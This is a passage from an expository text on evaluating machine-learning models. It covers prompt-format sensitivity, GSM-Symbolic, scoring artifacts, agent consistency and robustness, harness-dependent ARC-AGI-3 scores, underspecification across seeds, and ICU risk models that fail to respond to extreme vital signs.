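For a reworded prompt, the relation is that the two answers should mean the same thing. Other relations are inequalities, as in the consistency checks on language model forecasters. For example, adding "water is still coming through the ceiling" to an insurance claim should not lower the urgency a model assigns to it. The method is useful for free text because a tester can generate thousands of pairs of prompts without paying anyone to write reference answers.

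### Prompt formats in 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, avoided disputes about meaning by leaving the words of the prompt alone. They changed only its format: capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", and the numbering of options. They then measured the gap between the best and the worst format, which they call the spread:

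$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th format, $D$ is the set of test questions and $m$ is the accuracy. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. Adding formats can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged, so ten formats give a lower bound on the spread across all formats.

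Scores still varied widely between prompt formats for larger models and when prompts included more worked examples. Changing the format could also reverse which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 percent chance that it would trail by at least two points under another.

Language models can write variations of a prompt but cannot identify which are most effective, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025). *POSIX* (2024) proposes an index of prompt sensitivity and notes that the documents accompanying new models often omit the subject.

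### Changed names and numbers in 2024

A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the questions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and ran 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, which is calculated from the template, so the test measures accuracy as well as stability.

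They also added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
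|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the questions lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models' training data had included the originals.

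The evidence for this is weaker than their significance test suggests, because the test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. By this test, o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points is nearly 13 standard errors. But the model's scores on the 50 new sets vary, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the original questions are treated as one more set, o1-preview's score on them is only 1.8 standard deviations above its average, and Gemma2-9b-it's is 2.6 above. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the test that their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, prefer. The losses from the irrelevant clause are much too large for variation between sets to explain.

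All these models are old, and the strongest already handled new names and numbers well, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### Errors in the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way testers score the answers. A program that looks for the letter B will mark "evaporation" wrong, even if option B is evaporation. For multiple-choice questions, many testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. Those probabilities can depend on the format even when the written answer would not.

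Hua and colleagues gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 different templates. They scored the answers by the usual rules, then had a second language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Their text gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. They probably meant 1.7.)

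Rankings also became steadier. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A scoring program can also give steady rankings if it recognises equivalent expressions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, which has such a program, the correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a language model scored the answers.

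This criticism applies to the older results on formats. Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked the options by probability, and they found larger spreads when they scored the written answer by how it began. Some of the 76 points may therefore be scoring error, but the amount is unknown because the two groups tested different models.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, but these results support their conclusion less well than the paper suggests. Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 73 percent of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was only 52 percent, so whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for nearly half of those questions.

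Rewording prompts can change many answers without changing average accuracy. For example, accuracy stays the same if a new wording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. A developer comparing two models on 1,000 questions can mostly ignore such changes if she scores the answers properly, but they matter to someone who asks a single question about a medicine, because the wording may determine whether that answer is right.

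### The arithmetic of repetition

If a system succeeds in 90 percent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs in a row all succeed is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Testers write pass^k for the share of tasks on which all $k$ runs succeed, and pass@k for the share on which at least one does. If a system has a 90 percent chance of success on each run of every task, and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 43 percent and its pass@8 is practically 100 percent. To reach a pass^8 of 90 percent, it would need a success rate of 98.7 percent per run.

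Raising a system's average success rate to the eighth power gives its pass^8, the chance that it completes a task in all eight runs, only if failures are independent across runs. Consider two systems that each average 90 percent on 100 tasks. One fails the same ten tasks in every run and completes the other 90, so its pass^8 is 90 percent. The other has an independent 10 percent chance of failing each task in every run, so its pass^8 is 43 percent. A developer can identify the ten tasks that the first system fails and assign them to a person, but she can't do this for the second because its failures vary from run to run. A single run of either system would not show her which kind it is.

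### Consistency and robustness of agents

Repetition matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to search the web, edit files or change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and May 2026, and the newest included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing and calculation. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

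They ran every task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2.$$

A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. A task that always fails counts as consistent because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. With many runs, the first of the two systems above would score 1 and the second 0.64.

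Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time on every task should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because some tasks will look consistent by chance. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45 percent on that task, by the same calculation that gave 26 percent for ten extreme cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest pass criteria such as success in at least 95 percent of runs. A tester needs 59 runs without a failure to establish that with 95 percent confidence.

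An agent can reach the same outcome in different ways, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions in each pair of runs. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares their order. If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next, the frequencies are identical and the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the four actions, so the second score is 0.5. A further measure, resource consistency, falls as cost and running time vary more between runs.

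For robustness, they divide the success rate under changed conditions by the success rate under normal ones, and cap the result at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

They calculated this ratio for three kinds of change. First, they reworded each task five times with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, as real users might write it. Second, they changed the format of the data that tools return, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". Third, they made tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors.

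Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever a model allowed it. Results still varied because of tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how many requests a server is handling. Agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, but their robustness to rewording varied widely, and the latest models had improved only modestly.

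Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into an overall score. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The good scores for tool failures may owe something to a mild test. The nominal failure rate was 20 percent of calls. In the published pseudocode, however, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The agent then receives an error on only

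$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2 percent, of its calls.

Rabanser and colleagues may have found more sensitivity to rewording because they rewrote the request itself, while Hua and colleagues, who found stable accuracy, changed the template around a question. An agent that misreads a date early on may carry the mistake through every later step. Scoring error can't explain the τ-bench results, because that benchmark checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. It could explain part of the sensitivity on GAIA, which compares a short written answer with the expected one and allows only for minor differences in format.

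Like average accuracy, the ratio $R$ also misses changes that cancel out.

### New test questions in place of cross-validation

Nobody routinely cross-validates a large language model, because ten folds would require ten training runs, each nearly as expensive as the original. Outside testers usually can't retrain a commercial model, and they don't know which texts it was trained on. If a benchmark is on the web, its questions and answers may be among those texts. The tester cannot prevent this leakage by dividing up the questions, because the model has already been trained.

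Cross-validation is still possible for the parts that a developer fits herself, such as her choice of the best of 20 prompts.

Testing the model itself requires questions that were not in its training data. Templates such as those of Mirzadeh and colleagues can supply thousands, but each is a near-copy of a published question. Changing the numbers catches a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has memorised the steps. Researchers can also write new questions and keep them private. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention GSM1K, a set that imitates the style and difficulty of GSM8K and is not available to other researchers. Secrecy protects such a set from leakage, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes like those in τ-bench.

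### One model, two scores

Even with private questions, the score depends on the harness, the program that presents the tasks to the model, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The organisation ARC Prize showed this in September 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, consists of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses on a set of games that it calls semi-private.

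In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives some scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
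|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other. These scores come from different effort settings, but at equal effort the gap was still 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the Provider Adapter.

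Anyone who compares scores from different harnesses can mistake a change of harness for progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 percent. The improvement on that harness is still large, but much smaller than the one in the headlines.

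OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both. A company choosing between suppliers may prefer the Standard score, while one that has already decided to use OpenAI's context management will learn more from the Provider Adapter. A company that builds its own harness will have to run its own tests.

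## Models with equal held-out scores and different stress-test results

The program that trains a neural network starts from random numbers and goes through the training examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. A developer who changes the seed and trains again gets a different network, usually with almost the same accuracy on held-out data, so most developers keep whichever network they happen to have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such networks can perform very differently on stress tests. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many distinct models with equally good held-out scores.

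### How the data leave the choice open

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$. While nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows roughly as

$$I(t) \approx I_0\, e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - \gamma$. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. Then $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ fit the early weeks as well as $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ do, including held-out days from those weeks. But with the first pair, 9 percent of the population is ill at the peak, and with the second, 30 percent. A program that starts from a random guess and adjusts it until the curve fits will stop at a pair with this difference, but which pair depends on the guess.

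A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. Suppose every cat in a photo collection shows both its outline and its fur. Nothing in the training data favours the outline over the fur, so one copy of a classifier may rely mostly on outlines and another mostly on fur. Both copies label the held-out photographs correctly, because outline and fur occur together there as well. Coarse pixels remove the fur but leave the outline, so the copies' answers differ on pixelated photographs.

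D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use, in which models score well on the training data by learning a pattern that is wrong in use. Training more copies does not fix a mismatch, because the model with the best held-out score performs badly in use. An underspecified procedure may well produce a good model, but the developer can't identify it from the held-out scores.

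### Fifty copies of an ImageNet classifier

For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network that Google had pretrained on about 300 million pictures, on ImageNet 30 times. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller data set for a particular task. They tested all the copies on ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs, at its highest severity, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

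| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 copies scores about 4.5 standard deviations above the worst. For ResNet-50, this gap is about half a point on clean pictures and 11 points on pixelated ones. The size of the test set does not explain the larger gap, because with 50,000 pictures, the random choice of test pictures gives each pixelation score a standard error of only 0.18 points.

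A hard test does not necessarily reveal differences between the copies. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by fifty points on ObjectNet, yet its copies scored almost the same. BiT's much larger pretraining raised average accuracy on every test, but its copies differed more than ResNet-50's when image contrast was changed. All 30 BiT copies came from the same pretrained network, so the experiment does not show how much they would have differed if Google had repeated the pretraining.

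### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" to mean more than a test on extreme inputs. They describe three kinds of stress test, and their medical experiments include examples of two.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each one. Suppose two copies of a skin classifier each correctly classify 900 of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have dark skin. One copy is correct for 90 percent of patients in both groups. The other is correct for 828 of the 900 patients with lighter skin and 72 of the 100 with dark skin. A stratified test can reveal this difference even if no patient is extreme in any measurement.

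A shifted test measures accuracy on data from a different source, or on altered data. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina, changing only the seed for fine-tuning. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Photographs from a new camera can differ from the old ones in many small ways without being unusually dark, bright or blurred, whereas pixelation at the highest severity is both a shift and an extreme input.

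A contrastive test, like a metamorphic test, compares a model's outputs on related inputs, in this case pairs that differ in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of the language model BERT on sentences that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman", and measured how the outputs changed. Both sentences in a pair can be typical.

The medical evidence is stronger for retinas than for skin. In the skin experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied between copies by more than chance in each of four groups. The p-values, which give the probability of at least that much variation if the copies were equally good, were 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 2020 preprint did not correct for testing four groups. If the four tests are independent, there is an 11 percent chance that equally good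 copies would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower.

### What a stress test adds to cross-validation

Cross-validation evaluates a training procedure, not a single model, so all 50 ResNet-50 copies share one result and no choice of folds can rank them. A separate held-out set gives each copy its own score, but small differences between those scores may be due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that models from repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 had nearly equal accuracy on the underlying distribution. Their errors were largely independent, and some models scored higher because they happened to misclassify fewer of the test set's pictures. A developer who picks the model with the highest score on that test set is therefore choosing mostly by chance, and a larger test set would only show that the models are nearly equal. The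 exceptions included tests on shifted data, where the models' underlying accuracy did differ.

A developer can use a stress test to rank the tied copies if she chooses a test that fits the software's intended use. If the software will receive low-resolution pictures, she has good reason to pick the ResNet-50 copy with the best pixelation score, and she gives up about half a point at most on clean pictures. If it will receive sharp pictures of objects in odd positions, the ObjectNet results suggest that any copy will do. She still needs the held-out score to establish that the copies perform well on ordinary pictures.

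### When shifted accuracy follows held-out accuracy

Miller and colleagues found that a model's held-out accuracy often nearly determines its accuracy on shifted data. If it did so fully, there would be no need to choose a copy by stress test. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. After they converted both percentages into standard deviations on a normal curve, the points for many data sets lay almost exactly on a straight line.

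The line had an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of pictures collected by closely repeating the original procedure. The R² was 0.990 for pictures with artificial fog. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years and scored on the world region where they performed worst. Changing a CIFAR-10 model's size, training length or amount of training data moved the model along the line but seldom away from it.

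Miller and colleagues derived such a line for a simple case, in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with equal variation in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the two class centres by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that a classifier happens to use, so that last change hardly affects the scores. The result is

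$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{held-out}}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a model with 90 percent held-out accuracy scores 81.5 percent on the shifted data, and a model with 95 percent scores 87.5 percent. Both models get worse, but their ranking stays the same. Miller and colleagues conclude that where such a line holds, the developer can select the best model for the shifted data by its held-out score.

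The linear relationship was much weaker for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise, where R² was 0.44. Real pictures vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier can rely on a direction with little variation and do well on clean pictures, but noise of equal strength in all directions drowns out that information. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same directions as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

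The linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data disappeared on Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The shifted data come from a hospital that was not in the training set and that stains and scans its samples differently. Among models with 95 percent held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. Miller and colleagues still found wide variation after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so unlucky random seeds cannot fully explain it. Patches from the same slide or hospital also resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than patches. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but did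 not eliminate it.

### What divides the two sets of results

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of models in each study. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with practically the same held-out accuracy. Suppose the shifted scores of many models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a line through them has an R² of 0.99. The standard deviation around the line is then

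$$10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.99} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

The line describes the whole collection very well, and two copies with the same held-out score can still differ by a point or two.

How much the models' stress-test scores differ also depends on the type of shift. A new test set collected by the old procedure changes few of the features that one copy of a model could rely on more than another, while noise, pixelation and a new hospital's stains can change those features. Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction between their findings and those of D'Amour and colleagues. They also found that some ImageNet-C corruptions produced widely different scores among models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

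In some data, models with higher held-out scores do worse on stress tests. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the networks, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks together, which showed different results at equal held-out accuracy. They suspect that earlier studies missed inverse relations by comparing models this way. They found inverse relations to varying degrees in four of five other data sets.

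If nearly all the boats in a classifier's training photographs are on water, relying on water improves its held-out score but makes it worse at finding boats on trailers. Choosing a model for that task by held-out score would therefore favour the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch and distinguish it from underspecification. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also produce a negative correlation between held-out and stress-test scores.

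Developers can sometimes check, without labelling any shifted data, whether accuracy on that data closely follows held-out accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy on shifted data closely followed held-out accuracy, agreement on shifted data also closely followed held-out agreement. Neither relationship held on Camelyon17. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data fail when subgroups involve strong spurious correlations, such as the one between boats and water, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

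### Larger pretrained models

Few developers would pay to pretrain a large language model dozens of times just to compare the copies, so Yang and Park (2026) used a small model in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained a six-layer network 278 times, with different seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave it the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test combined cities from both groups.

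The copies' final pretraining losses, the errors that pretraining is designed to minimise, were all within 5 percent of one another. Their best accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and 216 of the 278 copies never rose above the range that Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalise. The 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss included two of the 15 best on mixed groups, compared with an average of 1.5 for a random choice of 27. Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning predicted accuracy on mixed groups somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.51, but the median copy reached 89 percent on the held-out data and many high-scoring copies failed on mixed groups.

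Yang and Park fine-tuned seven copies with 14 seeds each. The copies mostly kept their rank across those seeds, so the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. The BiT experiment repeated only the fine-tuning, so it may have understated the differences. Yang and Park attribute the differences between their copies to how each one represents the cities internally. Weak copies did better on mixed groups when trained to imitate a strong copy's internal representation, but not when trained to imitate its outputs.

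They repeated the imitation experiment with Pythia, a family of language models that its developers had pretrained several times with different seeds. In the 160-million-parameter version, imitating a strong copy raised a weak copy's accuracy on two-step questions from 25.6 to 40.3 percent, compared with a control that imitated itself. The method also worked in the 410-million-parameter version, though that is still small for a language model in 2026.

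The evidence for larger models is indirect, because it comes from comparing different models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 solved 94.5 and 95.0 percent of a set of mathematics problems. When the problems were thoroughly shuffled, they solved 56 and 70 percent, a gap of about three standard errors. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict, and found systematic differences in which value they favoured, even among models with similar training objectives. These results are consistent with large models being underspecified too, but differences in size or training data could also explain them.

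### Choosing a model by its stress-test score

A developer who trains 50 copies of a model and releases the one with the best pixelation score has made the stress test part of her training procedure. That score is biased upwards, as the best score is when she chooses among many settings by cross-validation. For ResNet-50 the bias would be tiny, because the standard error of 0.18 points is small compared with the real differences between copies. The selected copy should therefore keep nearly all of its lead on new pixelated pictures.

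Small stress tests are much less reliable for this purpose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models by average accuracy over subgroups, and in all but one data set the smallest subgroups had only two validation cases each. The selected models did significantly worse on the final test data, and the validation score was sometimes a misleading guide to the best settings. A model that is right half the time has a 25 percent chance of getting both cases right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 99.7 percent chance that at least one will get both right.

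Researchers who compare methods using a single training run of each can also mistake a lucky seed for a better method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to estimate how much this matters in medical imaging. Earlier researchers had calculated that 86 percent of the classification papers they examined had more than a 5 percent risk of falsely claiming to outperform another method. That calculation ignored variation between seeds, and accounting for it raises the amount of evidence needed for such a claim.

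Some developers use difficult cases to train models as well as to choose between them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two image-and-text models on examples with misleading correlations. As the share of such examples grew, accuracy rose on kinds of misleading correlation absent from the training data but fell on ordinary examples, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

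Even a large stress test measures accuracy only under the conditions it includes. A copy selected for its accuracy on pixelated pictures may be no better than the others in fog. Because its pixelation score was used to select it, that score is no longer independent evidence that it can handle changed conditions in general. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for training models for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. In its careful comparison on seven data sets, ordinary training did as well as methods designed for unfamiliar data.

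Researchers in this field reserve a whole source of data for the final test. A developer with tissue images from five hospitals could train on three, select a copy on the fourth and report its accuracy on the fifth. Pretraining can undermine this separation, because the network may already have learned from similar images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) finds that the standard protocol does not address this problem. If the result from the fifth hospital disappoints the developer and she goes back to choose another copy, she will need data from a sixth hospital for the final test.

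## Extreme vital signs in hospital risk models

Intensive care units record each patient's temperature, blood pressure and other vital signs, and risk models use these records to estimate the patient's chance of dying. The estimate should barely change when a thermometer is off by a tenth of a degree, but it should rise when the patient's temperature goes from 37 to 42 degrees Celsius. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), tested several models for this second property, which they call responsiveness. They constructed patient records with extreme vital signs, and most of the models rated many of these records as low-risk.

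### The models and their ordinary scores

Pias and colleagues mainly used MIMIC-III, a data set of 21,139 intensive care stays, 13.2 percent of which ended in death. The models use 17 measurements from the first 48 hours to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers repeated the tests on eICU, a data set of 30,681 stays, and on models that predict five-year survival for breast and lung cancer.

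They examined three intensive care models most closely. The first is an LSTM, a neural network that processes the measurements hour by hour. The second, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them. The third is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted summaries of the measurements, such as their means and minimums. All three issue a warning when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold (0.22 for the LSTM).

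*Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that extends the article, reports that the LSTM rated a held-out patient who died as riskier than a held-out survivor 85 percent of the time (its AUROC). Its accuracy was also 85 percent, but a model that never issued a warning would reach about 87 percent. It flagged 58 percent of the patients who died, and 40 percent of its warnings were correct.

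### From 30 to 42 degrees

Pias and colleagues built the test patients from five real survivors whose vital signs they considered healthy. For the temperature test, they replaced a survivor's 48 hourly temperatures with random values close to 30 degrees and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for each degree up to 42. The correct result was a warning from 30 to 35 degrees and from 39 to 42, and no warning in between.

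At body temperatures below 34 degrees, the channel-wise LSTM estimated the risk at 0.01 to 0.08, far too low to trigger a warning. The ordinary LSTM's estimate rose enough at low temperatures to trigger warnings in nearly half of all the critical cases. Neither LSTM responded to fever. The logistic regression's estimate falls as temperature rises, so it gives a patient at 42 degrees a lower risk than the same patient at 37.

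For each vital sign, the table gives the share of correct results from Pias's dissertation and the score of a model that never warns. The second score follows from the critical ranges. Systolic pressure is the blood pressure during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the lower pressure between beats.

| Vital sign changed | Never warning | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
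| Breathing rate | 13% | 65% | 13% | 59% |
| Temperature | 23% | 59% | 23% | 46% |
| Systolic pressure | 25% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Blood glucose | about 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 11% | 11% | 39% |

The article reports only the averages of the last three columns, which are 38, 22 and 38 percent. These averages make the models look better than they are because they include test patients with harmless values, for whom giving no warning is correct. A model that never warns would average about 21 percent. If the three models gave no false warnings at harmless values, then averaged over the six vital signs, the LSTM flagged about 20 percent of the critical cases, the logistic regression 19 percent and the channel-wise LSTM 1 percent.

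The neural networks did better when Pias and colleagues moved six vital signs into their critical ranges at the same time. The channel-wise LSTM flagged 69 percent of these patients, the LSTM 46 percent, and the logistic regression only 6 percent.

Another test used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye, speech and movement responses, with lower totals for deeper unconsciousness. The logistic regression got every case right, while the two networks got only a third right. The article's abstract states that the models missed 66 percent of the injuries, but that figure seems to describe only the networks. As an input increases, a logistic regression's estimate can move in only one direction. That suits the coma scale, where a lower score is always worse, but not temperature, which is dangerous when too high or too low.

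### Why the ordinary score does not reveal the fault

Extreme values are rare in the data. Among roughly 3,200 held-out patients, Pias counts 65 with critically high glucose, 29 with a critically low breathing rate and two with critically low glucose. Results for such small groups hardly affect the overall score.

A single vital sign also does little to distinguish patients who died from those who survived. In MIMIC-III, the mean temperature was 36.88 °C for patients who died and 36.95 °C for survivors. A network can therefore reach a low training error even if its output hardly depends on temperature, and ordinary training does not require the predicted risk to rise when a vital sign leaves its healthy range.

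The cancer models fit this explanation, although the two diseases also differ in other ways. In the lung cancer data, 84 percent of patients died, so the model had many severe cases to learn from. It flagged 80 percent of the test patients with altered tumour sizes. In the breast cancer data, about 13 percent died, and that model gave no warning at any tumour size.

A model that ignores temperature would pass a test of output stability, just as the overly insensitive digit classifier passed certification. Pias and colleagues warn that training a risk model for Lipschitz robustness could make the model even less responsive.

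### Choosing the extreme inputs

Changing one variable at a time shows which inputs have too little effect, but it soon produces impossible patients. In the systolic pressure test, systolic pressure goes down to zero while all other readings stay the same. Each of the five starting patients had a mean blood pressure above 72, and the mean must lie between the diastolic and systolic pressures. Every test patient with a systolic pressure below 72 therefore has contradictory readings. The tester can look up the correct output in a table of critical ranges, but those ranges describe real patients, whose other vital signs usually change too.

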